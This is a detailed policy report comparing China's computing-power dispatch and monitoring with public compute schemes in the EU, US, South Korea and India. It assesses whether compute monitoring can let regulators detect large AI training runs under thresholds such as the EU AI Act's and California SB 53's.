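On 3 June 2026 Shanghai's data bureau and communications administration published a call for computing partners. Companies had until 15 June to apply as suppliers, as users or as builders of the city's platforms, and each could choose only one role.

Suppliers had to promise to connect, report and provide a service. They also had to be legally established in Shanghai, have a good credit record and be able to invest in and run computing facilities. Officials would have experts review the applications and would publish the names of the successful companies.

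In return, the city offered recommendations and introductions to customers, and some partners could get policy support or money depending on their results. The notice specifies no penalty for companies that don't apply or for suppliers that break their promises, though a supplier that did so would presumably lose its place on the list and its chance of funding.

This is brokerage, with some conditions attached through possible funding. The city has not announced an amount, so it is hard to judge how much pressure the money puts on companies. A company that expects little funding can ignore the call.

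The notice also sets no minimum share of machines that a supplier must offer. A company with 10,000 chips could offer 500 and keep the rest for its own models. It would probably offer the ones it had most trouble selling, perhaps because they were slow or ran unfamiliar software. Voluntary platforms may therefore collect a lot of capacity that customers don't particularly want.

The best chips are especially hard to attract to a national dispatch system during a shortage. Tencent's capital spending grew by only 3% in 2025, to 79.2 billion yuan, mainly because it could not buy enough GPUs, according to China Securities Journal. A company that is short of GPUs has little reason to offer its machines to outside users.

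Shanghai has tried this approach before, under guidance from its Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization that called for "government coordination, market-driven" dispatch. The guidance aimed to connect at least four facilities with more than 1,000 PFLOPS of schedulable capacity, equivalent to about 1,000 H100s, by the end of 2023. The target was modest for a city of Shanghai's size, but four willing owners are enough to test whether contracts and software work.

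### How electricity dispatch differs

Gao Wen, director of Pengcheng Laboratory, also compares computing to electricity in *织就算力一张网*, and officials have borrowed the engineering term for connecting a power station to the grid. But a grid dispatcher's authority depends on several conditions that computing mostly lacks.

Electricity is a uniform product, while computing power varies. A factory can use electricity from any power station. For computing, planners must consider each task's urgency, budget and required chip type, a China Mobile product manager told the newspaper 人民日报 (2026). Unlike an order to supply 100 megawatts of electricity, an order to supply 100 PFLOPS would leave the owner to guess which chips, memory and software the customer needs.

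The grid is uniform partly because of regulation. The *加快构建新型电力系统行动方案（2024—2027年）*, a plan for the power system, requires technical standards and connection tests for newer equipment such as batteries and car chargers. Computing standards could make data centres more alike in the same way, though they won't make different makers' chips interchangeable.

Metering is also less developed for computing power than for electricity. An electricity meter measures what passes through a wire, and neither buyer nor seller has to rely on the other's software. Computing providers usually measure usage themselves, and their units differ. As of its 2025 action plan, MIIT still had to write rules for measuring, pricing and trading computing power.

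The duty to obey is the most important difference. Under China's electricity law and dispatch regulations, power stations must follow a dispatcher's instructions unless doing so would endanger people or equipment. This is because supply and demand on a grid have to match at every moment, and one station's failure to respond can cause blackouts far away. If a data centre refuses the studio's job, the studio has to wait or look elsewhere, but other data centres keep working.

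Running a stranger's job also carries risks that supplying electricity does not, because the owner has to let unfamiliar code onto its servers, possibly alongside confidential data. A private company could reasonably object even if the state paid the full price.

Compensation would be difficult to calculate. Power stations have established prices and, for some balancing services, separate payments. A data centre's loss would depend on how its chips were being used, which officials could not tell from the number taken. If they ordered a data centre to give up 400 H100s for eight hours, the 3,200 card-hours would be worth about 185,000 yuan at Fang Lei's price. But if the chips belonged to an 8,000-chip training run that had to stop without them, the lost computing would be worth about 3.7 million yuan, twenty times as much.

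Grid operators keep lists of customers whose supply they can cut in an emergency, in an order the government has approved. MIIT's action plan calls for backups, emergency plans and drills, but these are meant to keep the computing platforms running and don't let a platform take over an owner's machines. China's general emergency law allows governments to requisition private property in a disaster, with compensation, and officials could probably apply it to servers. Because this power is meant for exceptional events, it is a poor basis for dispatching everyday jobs.

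Computing dispatch and power dispatch may conflict. *算电协同的战略紧迫性与现实梗阻*, by the credit-rating agency researchers 李紫嫣 and 王鹏 (2026), describes the two as disconnected. At sunset a computing broker could send work to a data centre just as the grid operator wanted the centre to use less electricity. If the operator's request were binding, the data centre would have to delay the job and settle the matter with the customer later.

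### Who should combine the capacity

The case for central coordination starts with unused computing capacity. Xia Lixue of Infinigence told China Securities Journal that China's intelligent computing centres run at less than 60% utilisation on average. Fang said that most customers, unless they develop foundation models, can hardly use more than 20% of their GPUs' capacity in a single line of business.

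A central scheduler could put more of those machines to work and keep small bookings like the studio's from blocking a large training run. Some necessary work, such as agreeing on common codes or laying cables between hubs, is also too large for any customer to do alone.

Fang agrees that computing power needs to be pooled but wants users to do it. With fast links, an AI developer can buy some capacity from Fang's company and some from a competitor, then write its own software to divide the work. He expects competition between providers to lower prices and improve technology. The state's role would be to supply the infrastructure on which they trade.

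Fang has an interest in this arrangement, since his company has computing centres in at least eight provincial-level regions and would lose some control over its customers if a national platform assigned them. Still, large developers know which parts of their software can tolerate delay, which data they can move and how much a missed deadline would cost. A central scheduler would need to get this information from them, and they might exaggerate to get a better place in the queue.

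China Mobile's Hubei branch combines its data centres with other owners' idle capacity to serve start-ups that can't afford their own machines, according to 人民日报. Customers don't have to manage several providers, and no national body has to take control of the machines.

The NDRC's public position is fairly close to Fang's. Its spokesperson Li Chao said in June 2026 that market forces would be decisive in building the network, while the commission would coordinate departments and give policy guidance (Zhang, 2026, *China to accelerate construction of computing power network*). The commission also promised stronger monitoring and "market-based dispatch". Li's statement about markets is only moderate evidence of restraint, because the Five-Year Plan uses the same phrase for the whole economy. But it fits the documents on dispatch, which rely on voluntary participation.

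The hardest cases arise when there aren't enough chips. Tencent's Dowson Tong told China Securities Journal that dispatch is particularly important during shortages. If users choose their own providers, the highest bidder will usually get the chips. A government might prefer to put a hospital or a national research project first, and it can do so by renting capacity in advance rather than giving orders. Renting costs public money, but it also makes officials compare the project's value with the price.

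The present evidence suggests that the state should provide standards and long-distance links, while users or their brokers choose the machines. Idle chips alone don't justify central command, because owners who can earn money from them already have a reason to sell time on them.

### Ministries with overlapping tasks

Authority is unclear partly because the government splits responsibilities between agencies. The NDRC, which oversees the NDA, influences where data centres go and how much energy they use. MIIT regulates telecoms and has its own provincial offices.

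MIIT issued the computing infrastructure plan of October 2023 with several other bodies, but not the NDRC. Two months later, the NDRC and NDA issued opinions No. 1779 with three other agencies, including MIIT. Both documents promote dispatch across regions, and MIIT and the NDRC each went on to support their own platforms.

Local officials have to work with two monitoring systems. Chongqing's plan tells departments to connect the city's platform to the national monitoring and dispatch test platform and to carry out the automated monitoring that MIIT ordered. It gives the task jointly to the city's data bureau, development and reform commission, and communications administration. Unless these agencies share their data, a computing company may have to report the same machines twice.

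Shanghai's call for partners responds to the overlap by letting suppliers submit one application for two platforms, one belonging to the data bureau and the other to the communications administration. The notice cites opinions No. 1779 and a separate MIIT programme for small businesses as its basis, and gives a different telephone number for each platform.

Joint notices like this one and the joint census of 2025 suggest that the ministries cooperate reasonably well on specific tasks. The duplicate platforms and conflicting national totals suggest that neither side wants to give up its own system. They do not prove a bureaucratic fight, since ministries with different responsibilities might need different data.

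The unified platform in the November 2026 plan could end the duplication, since MIIT and the NDRC both issued the plan. Global Times does not name the platform's operator. MIIT controls telecom licences and has the 31 regional monitoring links, while the NDRC has more influence over sites and energy reviews. Either agency could run a broker, but a platform that made permits or power supply depend on accepting jobs would probably need both agencies.

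## National computing schemes outside China

The European Union, the United States, South Korea and India also have public schemes for sharing computing power. Their websites use much the same vocabulary of platforms and pooled resources as China's, but the schemes are mostly simpler, with a public body deciding who gets time on machines that the state owns or rents.

### Allocation and dispatch

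Allocation means deciding who gets computing time and how much, without choosing where each job runs. A university team might receive 10,000 GPU-hours (also called card-hours) on a public supercomputer, whose operator then runs the team's jobs in its ordinary queue. A state only needs to own or rent computers to allocate time on them, but dispatch requires other owners to agree or obey.

A government that rents 1,000 chips from a cloud company for a year and lends them to universities is allocating computing power, because it has already bought the time on them. This can look partly like dispatch because the company still owns the chips. The government would be dispatching if the company kept the chips for its own business and a public body sent the company jobs as they came in.

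To compare the schemes, suppose a start-up wants to adapt a speech model to a regional language. It needs 64 H100 chips for 30 days, or 46,080 GPU-hours.

### Europe's supercomputers

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) runs Europe's scheme, pooling money from the EU and participating countries for supercomputers. By April 2026 it had procured 12 supercomputers and was overseeing 19 AI factories, according to EuroHPC JU's *First release of the EuroHPC Federation Platform* (2026). An AI factory combines an AI-optimised supercomputer with a support service for companies and researchers.

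EuroHPC's announcement gives the number of machines rather than chips, so Europe's total is hard to compare with China's. Two of the machines are "exascale", which normally means at least one EFLOPS at 64-bit precision. If such a machine used chips like the H100, it would exceed 10 EFLOPS at 16-bit precision, which China uses for its measure.

EuroHPC allocates the EU's share of time on these machines. Up to 30% of that share can go to industrial AI projects, according to Adra (2025), an association for AI, data and robotics. Companies in the EU and associated countries can apply in one of three ways.

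| Access mode | Size of request | Speed | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Small tests | 2 working days | First come, first served, after checks of eligibility and technical fit |
| Fast Lane | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours over at most three months | 4 working days | First come, first served |
| Large Scale | More than 50,000 GPU-hours over at most a year | Two cut-off dates a month | Evaluation of competing proposals |

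The start-up's request just fits the Fast Lane. It would choose one supercomputer and get help from that machine's AI factory, under the terms in EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*. The computing time is free. In return, users acknowledge EuroHPC in related publications, contribute to events and submit a final report, according to EuroHPC JU's FAQ. EuroHPC therefore learns who its users are, what they proposed and what they say they achieved.

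The federation platform, which opened in April 2026, is the part of the scheme that sounds most like Chinese dispatch. It gives users one login for several supercomputers, a shared software catalogue and easier data transfers. Its features also include monitoring allocations across systems, according to the conference organiser ISC High Performance. But each supercomputing centre has its own procedures for scheduling jobs, and the platform leaves individual systems' services unchanged, according to *The EuroHPC Federation Platform (EFP)* (Lanzanova, 2026). AI factories will join only in later releases.

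Europe therefore allocates time on public machines and monitors its own allocations. It is also about to become a large buyer of computing time. In July 2026 EuroHPC JU (2026) opened a call for AI gigafactories, a new generation of much larger facilities, and said that it and several member countries would jointly buy time from the winners. Europe would still be allocating time, even if private companies owned most of the chips.

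### American machines, public and donated

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024 under the National Science Foundation (NSF). It connects researchers and teachers to computing, data and models from federal agencies and companies. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that NAIRR had reached about 900 research teams and educators by September 2026, when NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run a permanent operations centre. The award pays for coordination, a national portal and user support.

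The pilot's federally supported machines have roughly 3,500 GPUs, counting those listed individually in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026). About 1,360 of these are H100-generation chips, which together provide about 1.4 EFLOPS. Some of the machines also serve other NSF programmes, so NAIRR users can't use all of that capacity. China's 2,592 EFLOPS is nearly two thousand times as much, but the comparison understates American capacity because the Chinese total includes commercial data centres, while the American figure excludes them even though they hold most of the country's AI chips.

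Companies also contribute. NSF lists $20 million in credits for Microsoft's cloud and $24 million worth of computing on Nvidia's. These contributions depend on the donors' willingness to give. Dahan and colleagues report that the offers from Nvidia's cloud, Amazon and Google were paused by January 2026.

An applicant sends a proposal of up to three pages, and at least two reviewers judge it. They consider how well the project fits NAIRR's focus areas, whether the team is ready and experienced, whether the method is feasible, why the team needs NAIRR and how the team calculated its request. A committee with a representative from every provider then matches the approved projects to machines. It can change the amount requested or offer a different machine. Applicants who want only government-funded resources can ask to be hidden from the private partners.

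This matching is the closest American counterpart to a Chinese broker, since one committee places work on machines with many different owners. But the committee meets about once a month and places whole projects, and the owners sit on it. NAIRR allocates the federal machines and brokers the donated ones with their owners' consent.

The speech start-up might struggle to get computing time from NAIRR, because companies are only sometimes eligible and every project has to make its research products openly available. A decision on an application can take three months. NAIRR publishes the names of project leaders with details of their allocations. According to a copy of the call on the grants website Granted AI, project leaders must report on their progress, and the programme may share usage data with funding agencies. Projects may also lose time they don't use, according to the same call.

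The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is more centralised. The energy department built its platform to connect researchers with data, computing and AI tools, and more than 15 agencies now take part, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The order, as quoted by the supercomputing engineer Glenn Lockwood, includes secure cloud services and the national laboratories' supercomputers in the platform.

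The order also gave the energy secretary 90 days to identify available computing, storage and networks, according to a memo from the House Republican Policy Committee. This limited monitoring is closer to China's 2025 census than to its automatic reports. The inventory was meant to find resources for one scientific platform, so it did not need to cover every commercial data centre in the country.

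Researchers mostly get access to Genesis by winning project funding. The first round opened the shared platform to 342 organisations, including universities and companies, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026). The energy department and its laboratories lead 87 of the projects. Oak Ridge National Laboratory leases one of the machines, Lux, under a partnership with the chipmaker AMD and operates it with its own staff, an Oak Ridge director told GovCIO Media & Research. Genesis, too, allocates computing power, and the selection of research projects largely determines who can use it.

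### South Korea buys chips and lends them out

South Korea's government pays cloud companies to buy and run chips on its behalf. According to the OECD, its first large purchase was 13,000 GPUs for about 1.46 trillion won, with Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao as operators. Korean press reports usually put the number for public programmes at 10,000. A second project, worth 2.08 trillion won, will add 9,704 GPUs through Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and Elice Group, according to the news site Digital Today.

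In December 2025 the science ministry invited companies, universities and research institutes to apply for 2,296 Nvidia H200s and 2,040 newer B200s. Universities and institutes would pay nothing, and companies would pay 5–10% of the market price, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT to Support 4,000 Government-Secured GPUs*. Each project could receive at most 256 H200s or 128 B200s, according to Lokmat Times, so the start-up's request would have been well within the limit.

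The ministry received 514 applications for a total of 13,712 GPUs and approved 159 of them, allocating 4,224 GPUs, according to Digital Today. Universities got 2,624 GPUs, industry 1,288 and research institutes 312. Universities received about 31% of the 8,600 GPUs they had requested, almost the same share as applicants overall. This may mean that the ministry had no strong preference between sectors, or that it set rough quotas in proportion to demand.

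The ministry also gave about 3,000 of the 10,000 GPUs to programmes run by other ministries, and 264 of these went free of charge to small firms and start-ups, according to WowTale's *Korea’s National AI Project Puts 264 GPUs Within Reach of SMEs* (2026). The government had earlier promised about 6,000 B200s to a national project for Korean foundation models. The first 10,000 GPUs are too few for all three uses unless the model project counts as one of the ministries' programmes.

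The ministry regularly checks how much people use the chips it lends, and it can take GPUs back and give them to others. This is closer to the Chinese aim of keeping chips busy than anything in the American or European schemes. The ministry needs no new powers to do this because it paid for the chips. It doesn't monitor the chips that Korean companies buy for themselves, which may soon be far more numerous. In October 2025 Nvidia announced plans to supply South Korea with 260,000 GPUs, for both the government and large companies.

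The ministry also rents existing capacity from cloud companies. One of its 2026 calls sought at least 1,060 GPUs for industry, according to Digital Today, and Samsung SDS has supplied universities and research institutes under a related project since July. These programmes allocate computing power and monitor the state's own chips.

In August 2025 the ministry and its three operators discussed an integrated platform for distributing GPUs across the domestic AI industry, according to Asia Business Daily's *Baek Kyunghoon*. Such a platform could develop into a dispatch system if it included the companies' own chips.

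### India pays for jobs on private machines

India is harder to classify. Under the IndiaAI Mission, a programme worth about 104 billion rupees, private companies bid to supply GPU time on their own machines at fixed rates. The government approves users and pays part of their bills. The scheme had 15 approved providers by August 2026, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The government has also ordered a system of its own for Delhi, with about 1.1 EFLOPS.

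To apply, the start-up would need a government digital identity to log in to the IndiaAI portal. An official would then check its documents. The published criteria for start-ups include official recognition as a start-up, experience in AI, and either annual revenue of 5 million rupees or funding of 10 million rupees. Academics can qualify with, for example, 150 citations or an h-index of at least five, which means five papers with at least five citations each.

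Next, the start-up submits a proposal explaining its technical approach, expected impact and estimated costs. Requests for fewer than 5,000 GPU-hours pass automatically, but this one is nine times that size, so it goes to the programme's monitoring and evaluation committee. The portal accepts requests from the 1st to the 25th of each month, and the committee publishes its decisions on the 10th of the following month. If the start-up applied on 20 March, it would hear on 10 April and have 30 days to begin.

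The lowest bid for an H100 was around 140 rupees an hour, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). At that price, the whole job would cost about 6.5 million rupees. With the usual 40% subsidy, the state would pay 2.6 million and the start-up would pay the other 3.9 million to the provider. The state pays the full computing costs of companies that build foundation models, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*.

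India's system is best described as brokerage with a subsidy, under contracts that oblige the provider to serve approved customers. A public committee approves a project and its budget, but IndiaAI's published procedure doesn't extend to scheduling the jobs or moving them between data centres. The provider schedules them on its own machines. The system still looks a lot like dispatch, because a private data centre runs jobs that the committee has approved, and the provider has less freedom than a supplier on Shanghai's platform. The original 2024 tender required providers to meet requests for up to 100 compute hours immediately and up to 500 within two days, as Entrepreneur reported.

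The latest bidding round, for 10,000 more GPUs, changes this. Officials told Business Standard that the government would buy five years' worth of GPU time from the winners and hand it out as applications arrive. India's scheme would then move from brokering GPU time to allocating it, and the government would bear the risk that some of it goes unused. Buying every hour of 10,000 GPUs for five years at 115 rupees, the average bid in the earlier rounds, would cost about 50 billion rupees. The mission's whole budget for computing is 45.6 billion rupees, according to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*, so the government presumably expects lower prices or plans to buy fewer hours.

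The risk is real because India has more subsidised chips than its users currently need. Providers had "onboarded" more than 45,000 GPUs by June 2026, though onboarded GPUs aren't necessarily installed. In 2025, Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission* reported that two of the first ten providers had yet to deploy theirs. Even if all 45,000 were installed and as fast as an H100, they would amount to 45 EFLOPS, less than 2% of China's total.

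By August 2026 the Indian government had approved 237 projects for 9.3 million GPU-hours, which would occupy 45,000 GPUs for less than nine days. That figure probably leaves out the foundation models. The public register, IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users*, puts total subsidies at 13.3 billion rupees, enough to pay in full for about 115 million GPU-hours at the average bid. That would still occupy 45,000 GPUs for only three and a half months. Officials now plan to let providers sell their spare capacity worldwide at commercial prices, whereas a Chinese planner would more likely look for users in another province.

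The Indian government's register of the jobs it subsidises has columns for the applicant, the organisation, the number and type of GPUs, the provider, the subsidy, the list of services and the project's duration. According to the portal, there will also be regular audits. The register is comparable to the contract records that Xiamen collects, but it doesn't include hourly readings of how busy the chips are, which Xiamen also collects. It covers only approved projects, so it omits a provider's unsubsidised customers.

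### Machines in China, people elsewhere

These schemes differ most from China's in monitoring. China's ministries try to count AI chips regardless of who owns them or who pays for the work. The other four governments mainly track the machines and projects they pay for. A Korean official, for example, can find out whether a university is using the 64 GPUs it has borrowed, but would need another source to learn how many GPUs a private company has bought. Some governments also require reports from AI developers or cloud companies, but under separate laws.

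China also has brokers that look for capacity across many owners, and common codes for machines. The Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) criticises the Indian portal for its closed system, fixed quotas, few types of GPU and lack of standard open interfaces. Without such interfaces, a user whose provider is full can't easily move a job to another. Europe's federation platform removes some of these obstacles between public supercomputers, and could remove more of them if the centres agreed to share their queues.

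The other schemes have clearer rules than Shanghai's about who gets computing time. Indian academics can look up the citation count they need to qualify, and European start-ups should hear back within four working days. The NAIRR website lists the researchers who received time. Shanghai's published criteria cover which companies may supply its platform. Customers there mostly buy computing and don't have to persuade a committee that their work deserves it, which helps companies that have money but an unfashionable idea.

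Published criteria would matter much more in China if a national dispatcher began to prioritize some jobs over others during a shortage, because the public could use them to check whether a hospital came before a well-connected company. A right of appeal would also help, but China couldn't simply copy one from abroad. Neither IndiaAI's answers to applicants nor Dahan and colleagues' guide to NAIRR mentions an appeal, and the practical remedy for a rejected applicant in both schemes is probably to reapply.

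| Scheme | Machines and capacity | Who may apply | Who decides, and how | Price to users | What the government learns | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: EuroHPC | 12 public supercomputers; no total in chips | Companies, researchers and public bodies in the EU and associated countries | EuroHPC; order of arrival for small requests, evaluation for large ones | Free | Applications, allocations and final reports | Allocation |
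| US: NAIRR | About 3,500 GPUs in federally supported machines, plus donated cloud time | Researchers and teachers in the US; some companies | Reviewers on six published criteria, then a committee that includes providers | Free | Proposals, progress reports and usage | Allocation; brokerage for donated capacity |
| US: Genesis Mission | National laboratories' supercomputers, leased machines and secure cloud | Mostly teams with project funding | Federal agencies, through the choice of projects | Covered by the project | Funded projects; an initial inventory of available computing | Allocation |
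| South Korea | About 10,000 state-funded GPUs in private clouds, 9,704 more on the way, plus rented ones | Companies, universities and research institutes | Science ministry, by review of proposals | Free for universities; 5–10% of market price for companies in the main call | Regular data on use of the state's chips | Allocation, with monitoring of its own chips |
| India: IndiaAI | More than 45,000 GPUs from private providers | Start-ups, small firms, academics, students and public bodies | Automatic below 5,000 GPU-hours, a committee above | 60% of the bid price; nothing for foundation models | Users, providers, GPUs and subsidies for approved projects | Subsidised brokerage, moving toward allocation |
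| China | Mostly other owners' machines; 1,450 EFLOPS monitored in July 2026, 110 EFLOPS schedulable at the end of 2025 | Customers of the various platforms | Usually buyer and owner, through brokers | Usually a market price, less any vouchers | Capacity across many owners; in some cities also customers, contracts and load | Monitoring and brokerage, with national dispatch on trial |

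## Whether monitoring gives the state oversight of AI development

China's ministries collect a lot of information about privately owned chips, but this does not necessarily give the state oversight of AI development. Oversight here means that a public authority can find out that someone is building or running a potentially dangerous model and act in time to make a difference.

The case for saying that it does needs five premises:

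1. The system covers the computing that matters.
2. Its records show who runs what.
3. The records are true.
4. A body with a mandate over AI safety can read the records and act on them.
5. The amount of computing used is a fair guide to risk.

The argument requires all five to be true. If each independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true would be about one in three.

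### One training run in the national figures

Suppose a company trains a model for 90 days on 10,000 chips rated at one PFLOPS each, and achieves 40% of the rated speed. The total is

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations

That is three times the amount at which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Yet the chips add up to 10 EFLOPS, about 0.4% of China's intelligent computing capacity in September 2026. The official total was growing by 10 EFLOPS roughly every two days.

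| Record | How the run appears |
|---|---|
| National capacity | 10 of 2,592 EFLOPS |
| National utilisation rate | A change of at most 0.4 percentage points |
| Site | A centre with 10,000 chips, drawing about 12.5 megawatts before cooling |
| Customer | One company renting 10,000 PFLOPS for 90 days |
| Job | One training run of 3.1 × 10^25 operations |

An official who reads only national totals could not notice this run. Site records are much more useful, because only 52 facilities in China had more than 10,000 AI chips in September 2026. One inspector could visit them all in a year at a rate of one a week. But an official cannot tell from high usage alone whether a site is training one large model or running chatbots for a hundred companies.

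Customer records narrow this down by limiting how much computing a customer could have used. Even at full speed, the rented chips could perform only 7.8 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, so the customer can't have used them to train a model with 10^26, though it could easily have passed 10^25. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, call this kind of estimate compute accounting, and point out that a customer's total is an upper limit for any single job. The contract should also attract attention because it would be worth about 1.25 billion yuan at the price per H100-hour implied by Fang Lei's figures.

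The type of chip matters as much as the number. If the company had used 10,000 of the Huawei cards in Xiamen's worked example, rated at 280 trillion operations per second each, the cards would have performed 8.7 × 10^24 operations in the same 90 days, just under the European threshold.

### Computing outside the system

The NDA's platform monitored 59% of national capacity in July 2026. The remaining 1,000 EFLOPS or so would be enough for a hundred runs like this one at once. MIIT's system may cover more, but reports of its September announcement don't include a percentage.

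Platforms for public computing power leave out the chips that the largest computing companies own and can use to train models. This omission is especially important because Heim and colleagues, who list ByteDance and Tencent among these companies, observed in 2024 that the most advanced AI research was taking place at or with them.

Smaller developers are also starting to build their own data centres. Global Times (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the AI company DeepSeek was planning a one-gigawatt data centre in Ulanqab, where the energy company Envision had just opened a campus designed for a million GPUs. Assuming average Chinese cooling overheads, a gigawatt would power about 600,000 H100s. At 40% of their rated speed, they could complete the 90-day run in a day and a half.

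A ministry is unlikely to overlook a data centre that uses a gigawatt of power. It could much more easily fail to learn what the data centre is used for, because a company that owns its data centre has no cloud provider keeping a separate record of its work. Heim and colleagues therefore want the same rules to apply to a company's use of its own chips, so that it can't avoid them by calling that use internal.

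Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) pointed out that American export controls restricted the sale of advanced chips to China but not their use through the cloud. A register of machines in China would not cover training on chips rented abroad, even if the developer, its staff and the finished model were all in China.

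Cloud providers can monitor these runs because they know how much computing each customer uses. They can also cut off access at any time, whereas an exporter can't recall a chip it has sold. This helps the United States, but it doesn't help the Chinese government much, because its officials would depend on the developer or a foreign company to tell them about the runs. If China wanted to know about them, requiring its developers to report large training runs wherever they take place would help more than another monitoring platform.

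### What customer records can show

Banks must identify their customers and report suspicious ones, a practice known as "know your customer". Egan and Heim propose the same for companies that rent out large amounts of computing power. The provider would convert the chip-hours on a customer's bill into a number of operations and begin detailed checks before that number reached a set threshold.

In the example, the 10,000 chips could reach 10^26 operations after 116 days at full speed. If that were the threshold, the provider would have to finish its checks by then, or before signing if the customer asked for a contract longer than 116 days. It would identify the company's directors and its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately control it. It would also ask what the computing was for and watch for use that didn't match the stated purpose.

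Xiamen's system collects some of the same information for a different purpose.

| Subject | Egan and Heim's proposal | Xiamen's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | Those near or above a threshold | Every customer of a connected public centre |
| Identity | Company, directors and beneficial owners | Company name, organisation code and industry |
| Purpose | General description of the project | One of 13 fields of application, and a free-text description |
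| Amount | Total operations | Capacity rented each day and hourly load |
| Arrangement of chips | Type of cluster and network, as a suggested clue to purpose | Not included |
| Sent to government | Cases that match a high-risk profile | Everything |

The city gets a lot of data about small customers but lacks some of the most useful facts about large ones. For instance, an organisation code identifies only one legal entity, so a developer that rents through three subsidiaries in three cities could appear as three medium-sized customers. Nobody could add up their use without knowing who controls them. Companies have ordinary legal and engineering reasons to divide their work, so this can happen without any intent to deceive.

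Compute providers can also tell roughly what a customer is doing without reading its code or data. Heim and colleagues expected a leading training run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant load, with regular patterns of traffic between machines and little to the internet. They interviewed six commercial providers and found that providers often already collect this kind of information to improve their services.

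Xiamen's hourly readings would allow a cruder version. In the made-up data in the city's interface manual, one customer's GPU use rises from 48% at 5 a.m. to 95% at 10 a.m. and falls back to 45% by midnight, as it would for a service whose users sleep at night. GPU use during a long training run would be much flatter, but so would use during a large batch of scientific calculations. The manual's network reading also doesn't separate traffic inside the data centre from traffic leaving it. An official could make an informed guess from these readings and then ask the customer.

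Software can do better with more detailed data. Heim and colleagues cite experiments in which classifiers told ten kinds of AI model apart with 95% accuracy, using readings from more than 3,000 jobs. They warn that researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, under more controlled conditions than in a commercial data centre, and that customers might disguise their work.

Even a 5% error rate could be a nuisance. Suppose a regulator cares about five training runs among 1,000 large jobs, and the software wrongly flags 5% of the others. The regulator would get about 50 false alarms and at most five real cases. A small office could handle that number by telephone, but only if someone had already filtered out the small jobs.

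A provider can't currently confirm what data a customer used to train a model, or whether the customer tested the model for dangerous abilities, without looking at confidential code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will eventually help. It uses protected areas of a chip to let customers prove specific facts about a job while keeping the rest secret.

### Whether anyone can trust the records

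Billing records are good evidence against a dishonest customer, because the provider creates them and the customer can hardly alter them, but they are much weaker evidence against a dishonest provider. When a developer owns its data centre, it is both provider and customer, so no independent billing record exists. This is a serious gap because the largest developers are the most likely to own their data centres.

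Penalties also affect the quality of reporting. Egan and Heim give the example of a US rule that required banks to report large cash transactions. Regulators didn't enforce the rule between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp increase in reports, but also to more evasion by customers.

The published accounts of MIIT's monitoring order don't specify a penalty for false reports. Still, Chinese cloud companies depend on the ministry for licences, so they probably have more reason to cooperate than American banks did in the 1970s. That should get companies to file the reports, but the reports' accuracy depends more on how often someone checks them against the machines.

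A register of jobs would have a similar problem even if it were much more detailed than Xiamen's. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a register in which each data centre lists its training and inference work, the models and projects involved, and the size of each job. It concludes that a data centre could probably falsify such a register, because nobody would rerun the work to check it. This is less of a worry for a domestic regulator than for a foreign one, because Chinese officials can enter a data centre, question its staff and look at its electricity bills.

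### Who reads the records

Information about a dangerous training run is useful only if it reaches someone whose job is to deal with it. That is not the job of the telecom regulators who monitor China's interconnection nodes. The official plan for the nodes includes the word "safety" in its term for the monitoring system, but this refers to the safety of computing operations. The stated purpose of the monitoring is to manage the computing market from start to finish, and the plan does not mention the safety of AI models.

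Xiamen's manual doesn't mention it either. Neither document sets an amount of computing at which a developer has to notify anyone. An official who found the 90-day run in these records would see a large paying customer and would have no rule to apply.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI, assesses many generative AI services before companies offer them to the public. It also helped to publish the November 2026 roadmap for a unified computing platform. Its involvement in both seems the most plausible way for computing data to reach officials who deal with AI models, though the agencies would have to agree to share the data.

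The EU and several American states, by contrast, have laws and regulators for dangerous models but no national system for measuring computing power.

| Law | Threshold, operations | Status in early December 2026 | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk | 10^25 | In application since August 2025, with full enforcement since August 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office |
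| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 | Attorney general; developers report to the Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | A dedicated office in the financial regulator, and the attorney general |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Revoked in January 2025 | Nobody |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | A bill in the House of Representatives | Not yet law |

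The European rules on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025). Enforcement started a year later, and the Commission can now investigate developers, order them to correct problems and fine them (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A panel of 60 independent experts supports this work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

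California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

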